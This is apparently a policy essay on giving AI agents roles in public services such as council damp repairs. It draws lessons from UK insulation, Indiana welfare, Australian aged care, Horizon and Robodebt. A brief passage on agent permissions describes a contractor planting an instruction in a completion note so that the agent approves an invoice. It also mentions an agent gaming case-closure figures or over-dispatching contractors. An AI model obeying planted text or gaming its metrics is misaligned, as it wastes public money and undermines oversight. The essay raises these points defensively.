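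The government now requires coordinators to visit the site for high-risk work such as wall insulation, and no longer lets installers use several certification bodies to avoid scrutiny. TrustMark is offering an inspection to every household with external insulation, in a programme due to finish by May 2027. For internal insulation, the government instead writes to households and asks them to ring a helpline if they have concerns. Many people can't tell whether the insulation behind their plaster is sound, so this will probably miss a good share of the faulty homes.

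### Medical examinations for US veterans

Disability claims by American veterans come closer to the three-layer design. Software gathers evidence from a veteran's medical records, and private firms carry out most of the medical examinations. An employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs who has never met the veteran then uses the contractor's report to decide the claim, including how disabled the veteran is.

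If an examiner's report leaves out how far a veteran's knee bends, the official can see the gap and send the report back. But a report will look complete if the examiner guessed the angle instead of measuring it, and a quality reviewer who reads it will probably pass it too.

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most contractors had fallen well below the department's target of 92 per cent error-free reports. The department was behind with its quality reviews and relied on contractors' word that their examiners had completed the required training.

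In June 2022 the department's inspector general found that contractors were still not consistently accurate enough. The contracts gave the department too little power to hold firms accountable for poor work. Its quality reviewers were finding errors, but the procedures did not ensure that contractors corrected them before officials used the examination reports to decide veterans' claims.

These findings are several years old and can't show how accurate the examinations are now, but they suggest two rules for a service that uses AI agents. An error in an inspection report should stop the case until someone corrects it, and an agent can easily enforce this. The agency should also repeat a few examinations in full, because rereading a report won't reveal a made-up measurement. Repeating an examination is a burden on the veteran, so the agency should ask for volunteers, pay them for their time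 and let them keep the more favourable result.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A simple calculation shows when inspections will deter a firm that cares only about money. Let *s* be what the firm saves by skipping a step, *p* the chance that an inspector catches it, and *F* the penalty. Skipping the step is a bad bet if

***p* × *F* > *s***

or, put another way, if *F* is greater than *s*/*p*. A firm that saves £400 and faces a 5 per cent chance of inspection is deterred only by a penalty above £400/0.05, which is £8,000.

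That assumes the inspector notices every skipped step. The penalty has to be much larger if inspectors miss some of them or the firm can hide some of its jobs, and it can be smaller if there are other ways of finding skipped steps.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% inspection; inspectors notice every skipped step | 5% | £8,000 |
| 5% inspection; inspectors notice half | 2.5% | £16,000 |
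| 3% inspection; inspectors notice every one | 3% | £13,333 |
| The same, but the firm reports only half its jobs | 1.5% | £26,667 |
| 5% inspection, plus a 30% chance that the damp returns and the council traces it to the firm | 33.5% | £1,194 |

The insulation schemes failed this test badly. Installers who failed an inspection usually had to put the work right. If that costs £5,000 and the chance of inspection is 3 per cent, the expected cost is £150, so any shortcut that saves more than £150 is profitable. The National Audit Office suggests that some installers may have found it cheaper to fix the few jobs that inspectors saw than to do all of them properly.

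A council may find it hard to enforce an £8,000 penalty for skipping a £400 step, and many good firms would refuse to sign the contract. It could instead make one bad result trigger a check of the firm's other work. If a firm skips the step on 100 jobs, it saves £40,000, but a 5 per cent inspection rate gives inspectors a 99.4 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those jobs. If they notice the problem, the council can inspect the rest and make the firm redo all 100. At £1,000 per job, that would cost the firm £100,000, so it would lose money by cheating even though no single penalty is out of proportion.

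A firm can only pay a penalty if it still exists. TrustMark told the National Audit Office that 27 of the 194 businesses with overdue insulation repairs were no longer registered with it, and that some directors might close their companies and start again to escape their debts. A council can ask for a bond or an insurance-backed guarantee, but these may not cover the full cost of repairs. The guarantees on the insulation should cover up to £20,000, while the worst case TrustMark had seen cost more than £250,000 to repair.

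Suspending firms is another option if others can take over their work. The 38 installers suspended in the insulation schemes made up 81 per cent of the market for external wall insulation, according to *MPs blast govt's 'catastrophic' ECO retrofit scheme* (Tuahene, 2026). By January 2026, 22 of them were back at work after promising to fix their faulty installations. A council that depends on one repairs firm will find it even harder to suspend that firm, so it should keep a second one under contract, even if that costs more.

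Penalties also do little about incompetence. Some installers had probably not understood the standard, or had passed the work to people without the right skills. A fitter who doesn't know he has blocked a vent will keep doing it whatever the fine. He needs training and someone to check his first few jobs.

### What counts as proof that the work is done?

The council needs evidence about every job, including those it doesn't inspect. It has to guard against both bad work and work that never happened. In April 2026 the Serious Fraud Office announced an investigation into allegations that three companies had claimed for insulation where they did little or no work. It suspects that energy suppliers lost at least £44 million (*SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*). The alleged fraud is a different problem from careless workmanship, and some kinds of evidence are useful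 for detecting one but nearly useless for detecting the other.

| Kind of proof | What it is good for | How a firm can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-inspection | Finding bad work, including faults the tenant can't see | Choosing or paying the inspector; hiding jobs; covering up the work before anyone looks |
| Staged payment | Making the firm care about what happens after it leaves | Raising the price and writing off the last payment; getting a friendly supervisor to sign early |
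| Photographs with time and location | Showing that someone went to the home | Photographing only the good part; reusing or faking images; altering the location data |
| Confirmation by the resident | Catching missed visits, mess and damp that comes back | Pressing the resident to sign; relying on her not knowing what to look for |

Re-inspection is the most informative of these, but only if the council chooses the inspector and the jobs. The retrofit coordinators were supposed to check the installers independently, but they lost that independence because the installers were often their customers. The firm should not know in advance which jobs the inspector will visit. Some work also has to be inspected before it is plastered over, because checking it afterwards would mean damaging the plaster.

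Staged payment means holding back part of the price until a later check. In the damp case, the council might pay 80 per cent when the contractor finishes and the rest when a surveyor finds the wall dry three months later. If it holds back £400 and checks every wall, a contractor gains nothing from a shortcut that saves £400 but leaves the wall wet. The wait can be hard on small firms, which have to pay their workers in the meantime. The council should therefore pay promptly when the wall passes, and it shouldn't withhold the money if the wall is wet again because of a new leak.

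Photographs are easy enough to take that the council can require them for every job. Installers in the insulation schemes already had to take them, and most of the external insulation was still defective. A photograph can show a neat finish over a badly sealed edge. Photographs are more useful if the council decides what they must show, such as the bare wall, the moisture meter's reading and the new pipe, each before the contractor covers it up. An agent can check straight away that the pictures are there, ask for a missing one before the contractor leaves and search for copies from earlier jobs. It could also send a code when the contractor arrives and ask him to write it on a card beside the wall, which would make old or invented pictures harder to use, but the council still couldn't determine from any of these checks whether he had found the right leak.

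The tenant is the only person who sees the wall every day. She can say whether anyone came, whether they left a mess and whether the mould has returned, and her report costs the council very little. The last row of the penalty table shows how much tenants' reports can add to a small number of inspections. But her signature on the day of the repair is weak evidence, because she may want the workers to leave or feel that she has no right to object. One householder in the insulation schemes said the firm had told her not to complain because she "got it all free". It is better to ask her several weeks later, without the contractor present, and to ask whether the wall feels wet instead of whether she was satisfied.

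Some residents won't reply at all. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the energy department's most senior official describes how his staff tried to persuade more households to accept an inspection (Brearley, 2026, *PAC report on energy efficiency installations*). They held sessions with translators at mosques, churches and temples, advertised on community radio and knocked on doors in five towns and cities. He says bookings rose but gives no figures. A council should likewise treat a tenant's silence as missing information, and inspect some of the households that don't reply.

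The damp service could sensibly combine photographs of every job, a question to every tenant after six weeks, a moisture check before the final payment and full inspections of a random sample of jobs. The moisture check could be brief. Council surveyors should do the full inspections and spend more of their time on new firms and on firms whose tenants report the damp coming back.

### What can an AI agent order by itself?

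An agent that can send a contractor to someone's home is spending public money and putting people at risk. The damp service described earlier let its agent book visits and flag possible emergencies, but an official had to approve repair work. Once the council has agreed prices with its contractors, it can define more exactly what the agent may do alone and what needs approval.

| The agent may order alone | An official must approve |
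|---|---|
| An inspection at an agreed price | Repairs found necessary by the inspection |
| An emergency visit to make the home safe, up to a fixed cost | Any emergency work above that cost |
| A return visit to correct failed work at the firm's expense | A decision that the firm must pay, if it objects |
| A new appointment time within the legal deadline | Cancelling an emergency visit or letting a deadline pass |
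| Missing photographs or documents | Final payment, penalties and suspension of a firm |
| Nothing involving gas, asbestos, structural work or cutting off a supply, beyond the emergency alert itself | All such work, with advice from a qualified person |

As well as a limit on each job, the council should set a daily total, perhaps twice that of the busiest normal day. With only a £200 limit per job, an agent that misreads a common phrase could order 2,000 needless emergency visits at £150 each, spending £300,000. It would also tie up contractors needed for real emergencies. When the agent reaches the daily total, the system should call an official to decide what to do with the remaining reports, because refusing them could leave a family in danger.

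The booking system should enforce these limits and add up orders for the same address. Otherwise, a £900 repair could go through as five £180 orders, either because the agent made a mistake or because a contractor who knows the limit suggested splitting it.

The agent that orders the work should not also accept it as complete. If the council judges an agent by how many cases it closes, accepting thin evidence will improve its figures. Contractors may also learn to exploit the agent. For example, a completion note might include a sentence telling the agent to approve the invoice, and a language model could mistake it for a genuine instruction. The payment system should rely on the surveyor's result or the approved photographs, and treat anything the contractor writes as an unverified claim.

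The out-of-hours phone line for British landlords still relies on people to choose whom to send, and its speed isn't evidence that the right person went or that the repair lasted. A landlord that wants to let an agent dispatch contractors could assign routine reports at random to the agent or to staff, then count how many homes in each group needed a second visit within 90 days. With 1,000 jobs in each group, a rise in repeat visits from 10 to 14 per cent would be fairly clear evidence of a difference. The landlord should also count needless visits and late responses to emergencies, because an agent could reduce repeat visits by sending more contractors than each job needs.

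### How can the council protect contractors?

If an AI agent makes a mistake, the contractor it sends could be injured. The agent might tell someone to drill into a wall without passing on a survey that found asbestos, send a decorator to a leak beside live wiring, or book a roof repair at night in a storm to meet a 24-hour deadline.

British safety rules require a client such as a council to give contractors the information it has about hazards before construction work begins, and using an agent does not remove that duty. Each order should include the asbestos record, known electrical faults and any other hazards on file. If the agent can't find the asbestos record, it should report that the record is missing instead of leaving the space blank. The booking system should offer gas work only to firms with the legally required registration.

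The contractor must also be able to refuse dangerous work. British workers have some legal protection if they refuse work they reasonably believe puts them in serious and imminent danger, but self-employed subcontractors may not. The council can include a right to refuse in its contract. Anyone on site should be able to stop work, ring a named official at any hour and be paid for the visit. The agent must not count the stop as a failure or offer the firm fewer jobs afterwards, or workers will soon learn to keep working when it is unsafe.

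If the AI agent sends a contractor to the wrong flat, the council should pay for the wasted journey. If the agent changes an order halfway through a job, the contractor should have to accept the new version before it takes effect, and both sides should keep a copy of the old one. Contractors also need a way to confirm that an order came from the council, particularly if the order involves entering a home or turning off somebody's heating.

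Firms also need protection from faulty inspections, particularly if penalties are high. Suppose inspectors check 5 per cent of jobs and wrongly fail 2 per cent of the good ones. A careful firm that does 200 jobs a year has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful penalty, and an £8,000 penalty could ruin a small business. In the insulation schemes, two groups of inspectors used different standards, and one found major defects about twice as often as the other. The council should tell firms exactly what its inspectors will look for, show them the evidence when they fail, and let them ask for a second inspector before it collects a penalty.

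## What goes wrong when layers hand over cases or disagree?

If an agent leaves an asbestos survey out of a work order, the contractor doing the drilling won't know about a danger the council already knows about. Indiana had similar problems on a much larger scale after it divided its welfare work between state employees and outside firms.

### How Indiana lost track of its cases

In December 2006, Indiana Governor Mitch Daniels signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, with a group of firms led by IBM. The State of Indiana (2006) announced that its own employees would make every final decision on food stamps (SNAP), cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The firms would receive and process the information those employees needed. As written, this arrangement was consistent with SNAP's limits on contractors.

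Until then, a household usually dealt with one caseworker in its county office. Under the new system, people applied online, by telephone or by fax. Their papers went to a document centre, and whichever worker was free took the next task in the queue. A woman who explained her situation on Monday might speak on Thursday to a different worker who knew only what the first had typed.

The state had reasons to want a change. In its account of the project, IBM put the old system's error rates at 15 per cent for food stamps and 30 per cent for Medicaid, and noted that a family moving to another city had to start again with a new caseworker and new documents. IBM was promoting its work, but a family with a single caseworker does depend heavily on that person being careful, fair and available.

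The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and had persistent call-centre problems, late decisions, data errors and high staff turnover, according to Midpage, a legal research site that summarises the later court case. Louisville Public Media (2017) reported that residents also complained of lost documents. If a centre misplaces only 2 per cent of documents and each household sends ten, about 18 per cent of households will have at least one missing.

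The political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana's combined error rate for food stamps rose from 5.9 per cent in 2006 to 19.4 per cent in 2008, mostly because of wrong refusals. Her starting figure is far below IBM's 15 per cent, so the two probably measure different things, and the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Besides the handovers, the recession and a series of natural disasters contributed to the rise by bringing in many more applications while the system was still new.

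Eubanks also describes Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in 2008 because she was in hospital with cancer. She had phoned to explain, but the state ended her benefits for "failure to cooperate". She won her appeal the day after she died. An official who saw only a missed appointment could have followed the rules correctly and still ended her benefits. Keeping the final decision with a state employee did not help, because her explanation never reached that employee.

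In July 2009 the state and IBM adopted a plan to correct the problems, but the state cancelled the contract later that year, after paying IBM about $437 million. According to eWeek, the state then planned to send calls directly to the counties, where caseworkers would manage cases again, and to keep the two call centres for simple changes such as a new address. This was a more sensible division, because a family's circumstances often need more explanation than a new address when one worker hands a case to another.

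The lawsuits lasted far longer than the service. Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. In 2012 a trial judge rejected the state's claim and ordered it to pay IBM $52 million in total, remarking that "Neither party deserves to win this case", as Law360 (2012) reported. The contract set detailed performance standards, but the judge did not consider IBM's failures a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the breaches were material when taken together, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*.

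In 2017 another judge awarded the state $128 million and IBM nearly $50 million for equipment and fees, leaving IBM to pay more than $78 million (Fortune, 2017). The Supreme Court upheld the state's main award of $125 million in 2019, almost ten years after the cancellation (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019). Litigation is too slow a way for a council to find out whether its handovers work.

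### Can an assessor overrule the algorithm?

In Indiana, information did not reach the people making decisions. In Australian aged care, an assessor may pass on everything the form asks for and still be unable to change a result she believes is wrong.

Australia's Support at Home program, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, and a second rates how urgent the case is. An error of one level can cost a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

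This is much like the three-layer design, though neither algorithm is an AI agent. Many of the interviewers work for outside organisations, which won A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts in December 2024, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO). The funding algorithm considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets her needs, and "compounding factors" that make her case more complex. The public rules set out how the first two work but did not include the equations for the third.

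In May 2025, official guidance still let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). The government had decided to remove that power more than a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget, according to evidence later given to a Senate hearing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, show who could change what when the scheme began.

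| Person | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Use clinical judgement when filling in the form; write the support plan; recommend short-term, transition or residential care instead | Change the funding level for ongoing home support |
| Assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision | Ask for the correction of an error within 42 days | Approve a different level because the result seems wrong |
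| Older person or registered supporter | Ask the department to reconsider within 28 days of receiving the decision | Have the assessor change the level on the spot |

The department reasoned that the law set fixed criteria for each level, so nobody could lawfully choose a different one, and that people with similar needs should get the same funding. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. When an assessor used the remaining override, the software prompted them for a reason. The department planned to monitor these overrides and raise improper ones with the contractors.

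Officials answered worries about lost clinical judgement by pointing out that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, but these were weak support for removing the override. They came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, but considered only whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such a system for a period before letting it affect funding, and said its review did not cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. It also noted that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial.

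The department later cited more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. But officials told a Senate committee that there had been no audit of the final version and no consultation on it, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

### What the reviews found

Requests to reconsider aged-care decisions rose almost sixfold after the change. Liao gives the results of 541 of them in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department decided 224, confirming 92 of the original decisions and changing or setting aside 132 (59 per cent). People withdrew another 215 requests, and the remaining 102 came from people with no legal right to ask.

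The rate is high, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm is wrong, since complaints are not a random sample. A reviewer may also change a decision because of new medical evidence or a mistake in the original answers. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have got what they wanted another way and others may have given up.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published the fullest review on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had run the system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal power to replace a result even if they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also wrote that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework and perhaps still did, according to Orange City Life's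 *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically right or estimate how many were wrong, so his report is evidence about the checks around the algorithm, not its accuracy. The department had also not checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report by the Guardian. This is a concern for proposals to give assessors more power, because the quality of an override depends on the person making it.

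### What changed in 2026?

In 2026 the department began to let assessors reopen a finished assessment and amend the answers. Critics called this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box. But if the answers are right and the result still looks wrong, she can get a better result only by replacing true answers with false ones. The algorithm would then appear from the records to have worked well, and the department might use the false answers to adjust it.

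*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that in the middle of the year the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, which the government voted against, and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism. In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer disputed results to the department. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

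The Ombudsman wants the law to go further and let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. A Senate committee has since called for a similar change, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The difference between letting a delegate decide and referring the case to the department is largely time. A delegate who knows the case could correct it that week, while a referral joins a queue, and an older person may need help getting out of bed in the meantime.

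### The disability scheme

Australians have argued for years about the same question in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. A previous government wanted contracted health professionals to assess people with a tool that sorted them into 400 "personas", each with a budget. It dropped the plan in July 2021 after disabled people objected. In 2023 the scheme's software still suggested a typical package based on age, disability and level of function, but staff could modify it and an official had to sign off the plan, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. The minister at the time, Bill Shorten, promised to keep this arrangement.

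Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme's move towards software that generates a budget after an assessment of the person's needs. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on an internal briefing which said that staff would have no discretion to amend the plans the software produced. As in aged care, assessors would then influence the budget only through the answers they enter, and the official who approves it would be unable to adjust it. The final rules may differ from that plan. Australia has spent a year arguing over how to restore an override in aged care, which suggests settling how staff can override the software before the scheme depends on its results.

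### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office is an older and far worse example of an organisation trusting its software over the person on site. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches under contract. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. If Horizon recorded more money than was in the branch, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference.

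Some of the shortfalls were false. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create them, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. By then the courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself. Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions in 2024.

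Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helplines 91 times in 2004 about losses he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won. Subpostmasters like him had no button in the Horizon software for disputing a figure, and they couldn't see all the data they needed to prove it wrong. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem, so people with the same complaint did not find each other for years. The Post Office was also in effect judging its own case, because it was claiming the money and had chosen the software.

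Horizon was accounting software with no AI in it. It usually worked, but that did not make a subpostmaster's guilt likely when it reported a shortfall. Suppose that, out of 10,000 branches, a fault creates a false shortfall in 50 each year, and subpostmasters steal from another 50. The software is right about 99.5 per cent of branches, but a shortfall it reports is as likely to come from a fault as from theft. Honest mistakes at the counter would make theft less likely still. The same reasoning applies if a contractor says a wall is soaking and the agent has recorded "condensation". The agent's good overall record doesn't settle which of them is right in the rare case where they disagree, and only the contractor has touched the wall.

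### Five rules for handovers and disagreements

Five design rules follow fairly directly from these failures. None of the cases tested the rules, so the table gives a judgement about what each rule might have changed.

| Rule | Indiana | Aged care | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared case record | Helps if calls and documents actually get into it | Already largely in place; people also need to see how the result came about | Harmful if one side can alter it and the other can't inspect it |
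| A field for facts the form does not ask about | Could have said why Young missed her appointment | Little use unless somebody can act on what it says | Could have marked a shortfall as disputed |
| Power for the person on site to stop work | No one was on site; a call handler could have paused the cut-off | An assessor could hold a doubtful result before it took effect | A subpostmaster could have frozen the debt during an investigation |
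| A named official who resolves conflicts | Gives each case an owner again | Needs a legal power that delegates lacked in 2025 | Must be independent of the Post Office |
| A count of overrides | Successful appeals would have revealed wrong refusals | Shows where assessors and the algorithm disagree | A count of disputed shortfalls would have connected the complaints |

The shared record should keep the tenant's original words and photographs beside the agent's summary, and show who or what made each entry. It should also log any change to an old entry. The contractor needs only part of this record. For example, he should know that a child with breathing trouble sleeps in the room, but he doesn't need the boy's hospital letters.

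**The extra field** is for anything the form doesn't ask about, such as a grandmother on oxygen in the room next to the one with the mould. If nobody reads the field, it is worse than having none, because the contractor will think he has passed the warning on. The official should therefore have to mark each note as acted on or not, and give a reason. She should also see the contractor's own words, since an agent's summary may drop the detail that matters.

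**The power to stop** has to cover more than dangerous drilling. A contractor who finishes everything in the order but finds a second leak should be able to keep the case open. In benefits and care, stopping should mean that current support continues while someone checks, so that an older person doesn't lose help because of a dispute. Because some contractors may stop jobs to get paid for another visit, the council should compare how often each firm stops them.

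The named official needs the authority to change the result, money to act on the decision and a deadline, perhaps one working day for an ordinary case and an hour for a possible emergency. She should not manage the agent or the repairs contract, because that would give her reasons to prefer one side's account. The tenant and the contractor should both know how to reach her.

**The count of overrides** is easy to misuse. Australia's department monitored overrides so that it could discourage those outside its guidance. It could have used the same count to find where the algorithm was failing, for instance if assessors kept trying to raise the level for people with dementia. The count should include requests that the system refused, because otherwise a ban on overrides brings it to zero even when assessors still disagree with the algorithm. Small differences between assessors may be due to chance.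 If the usual override rate is 10 per cent, an assessor with 200 cases could easily record anything from 6 to 14 per cent. A rate of 25 per cent deserves a closer look, although that assessor may simply have harder cases.

### The case against easy overrides

The Australian government removed the override to make funding more consistent, a reason that critics of the change sometimes pass over too quickly. If assessors can change results freely, two people with the same needs may get different funding because one had a generous assessor or a daughter who knew what to say. People with less education, weaker English or nobody to speak for them would probably do worst. Assessors could also favour families they know, especially in small towns. Experiments on human oversight have found that reviewers also change correct results to wrong ones.

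Overrides also cost money. If assessors moved 10,000 people up one level at an average of A$10,000 each, it would cost A$100 million a year. With a fixed budget, other people would wait longer, and over 106,000 were already waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics. That argument is weaker if money is going unspent, and one member of parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. The minister blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers.

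Consistency is also less valuable if the shared result is wrong. An algorithm that underrates dementia will do so for everybody with the condition. Horizon, too, applied the same accounting rules in every branch. The best argument for a strict algorithm is that its errors are easier to find and fix once for everyone, but this is true only if somebody looks for them and people outside the agency can inspect the rules.

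A controlled override could keep most of the consistency. The assessor would propose a different result and name the fact the algorithm missed or underweighted. Someone from a different organisation who doesn't know the family would decide within a few days. The agency would publish how often overrides raise and lower results for each region and group of people, and check a random sample of accepted and refused proposals. If the same reason kept appearing, the agency would change the algorithm so that people whose assessors never asked for an override would benefit too.

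Australia could find out fairly cheaply how much consistency it would lose. It could send two assessors separately to a random sample of homes and ask each to choose a funding level before seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors usually agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the algorithm would probably be wrong and overrides would help. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, letting either of them override it would mostly replace one kind of error with another.

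## Who answers for harm, and how is it put right?

An override helps only if somebody uses it. Suppose nobody does in the damp case. The official approves the "routine" rating that the AI agent based on the wrong earlier case, and six weeks later the contractor paints over the mould without finding the cracked downpipe. In January the boy goes into hospital with breathing problems, and his mother asks who is responsible. The official says she relied on the file. The contractor says he did what the order asked for. The company that supplied the agent says a person approved the agent's output.

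### Accountability when all three layers fail

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an ombudsman, a council committee or a manager.

An AI agent can't be the actor in this sense. It can produce an explanation, but nobody can fine or discipline it, and switching it off is a repair rather than a penalty. A person or an organisation has to answer for what the agent did, and needs records to do so. If the council didn't record which old case the agent relied on, nobody will be able to tell the Housing Ombudsman why the report became "routine".

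Because so many officials contribute to a government decision, it may be difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish someone who had no real part in the decision, and blaming everybody together lets individuals escape judgement. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently.

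In the damp case, those questions concern people the tenant never met. A manager may have assigned the official 60 files a day, which leaves eight minutes for each. Someone else may have decided not to show the official the earlier case beside the agent's rating.

The council could also have predicted that such cases would happen. Suppose it receives 5,000 damp reports a year, the agent misjudges 4 per cent of them, the official misses 61 per cent of those errors (the rate in the programming experiment) and the contractor botches one repair in ten. If the failures are independent, about 12 cases a year will involve all three. Whoever approved the design accepted roughly that number, even if they never calculated it and each case may look like bad luck to the people involved.

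The blame is still likely to fall on the official. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, a skill that automation had given them few chances to practise. Much of the discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes.

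The contractor could end up in the same position, since he was the last person to touch the wall. Either of them may be at fault. The official was careless if the file held a photograph of the mould and a note of the boy's cough and she approved it without looking. If she had only eight minutes and no way to see the earlier case, most of the fault lies with the people who designed her job. The contractor should have looked for a leak if his order covered the cause of the damp, but perhaps not if it said only "treat mould".

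The tenant shouldn't have to work any of this out. Bovens notes that a forum can hold a whole organisation to account, so the council can answer to her first and then establish what each person and firm contributed.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government removing staff from a decision and then taking years to settle who was responsible, although it used fixed rules rather than AI. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages.

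The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's annual pay from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, and asked them to explain any difference. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

The law based benefits on what someone earned each fortnight, so an average was reliable only for people with steady pay. Suppose a student earns $26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income.

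| Per fortnight (illustrative) | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income she reported | No report needed | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Income she appears to have hidden | None | $1,000 |

If each dollar of income above $100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates that the department overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

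The department often averaged pay over the employment dates the employer gave instead of over the whole year. That avoided the problem only if the dates were right and the pay was steady.

Staff used to catch such mistakes. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigate the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide pay details. For 2016–17 the department planned 783,000 reviews, almost 40 times as many, and it stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers.

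This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to show that she hadn't been overpaid, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told her to keep. Early in 2017 a whistleblower warned that staff weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

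A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, later called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But putting people back would not have been enough. Staff had applied the new approach by hand for a year before the software was ready, covering 100,000 discrepancies, and an official who averages the student's pay on a calculator gets the same $5,850. Human review helps only if the reviewer can get better evidence and is allowed to reject the method.

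The department's statistics also made the system look sounder than it was. About 20 per cent of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing. Glenn accepted that this was not an error rate, since manual reviews had produced a similar figure. But the other 80 per cent could include people who never saw the letter or couldn't find their payslips. The Royal Commission found that if the full scheme matched its pilot, 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

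### Who answered for Robodebt?

The first serious inquiry failed because officials misled it. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters, website and telephone help, but found its debts accurate on the information available to the department. Officials had given his office a false account of legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In Bovens's terms, the forum asked questions but the actor did not explain itself honestly.

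In July 2023, the Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that the Cabinet understood the proposal and that it was lawful. The Conversation reported that he rejected the findings against him as wrong and unsubstantiated. The Royal Commission also referred six people, including Morrison, to the new anti-corruption commission.

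In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six, both public servants, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

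These results are less contradictory than they may seem, because a minister can fail to check whether a scheme is lawful without being corrupt, and the anti-corruption commission had to decide only whether particular conduct met a legal definition. But people given false debts could reasonably feel they had waited almost three more years to learn that hardly anyone would face consequences.

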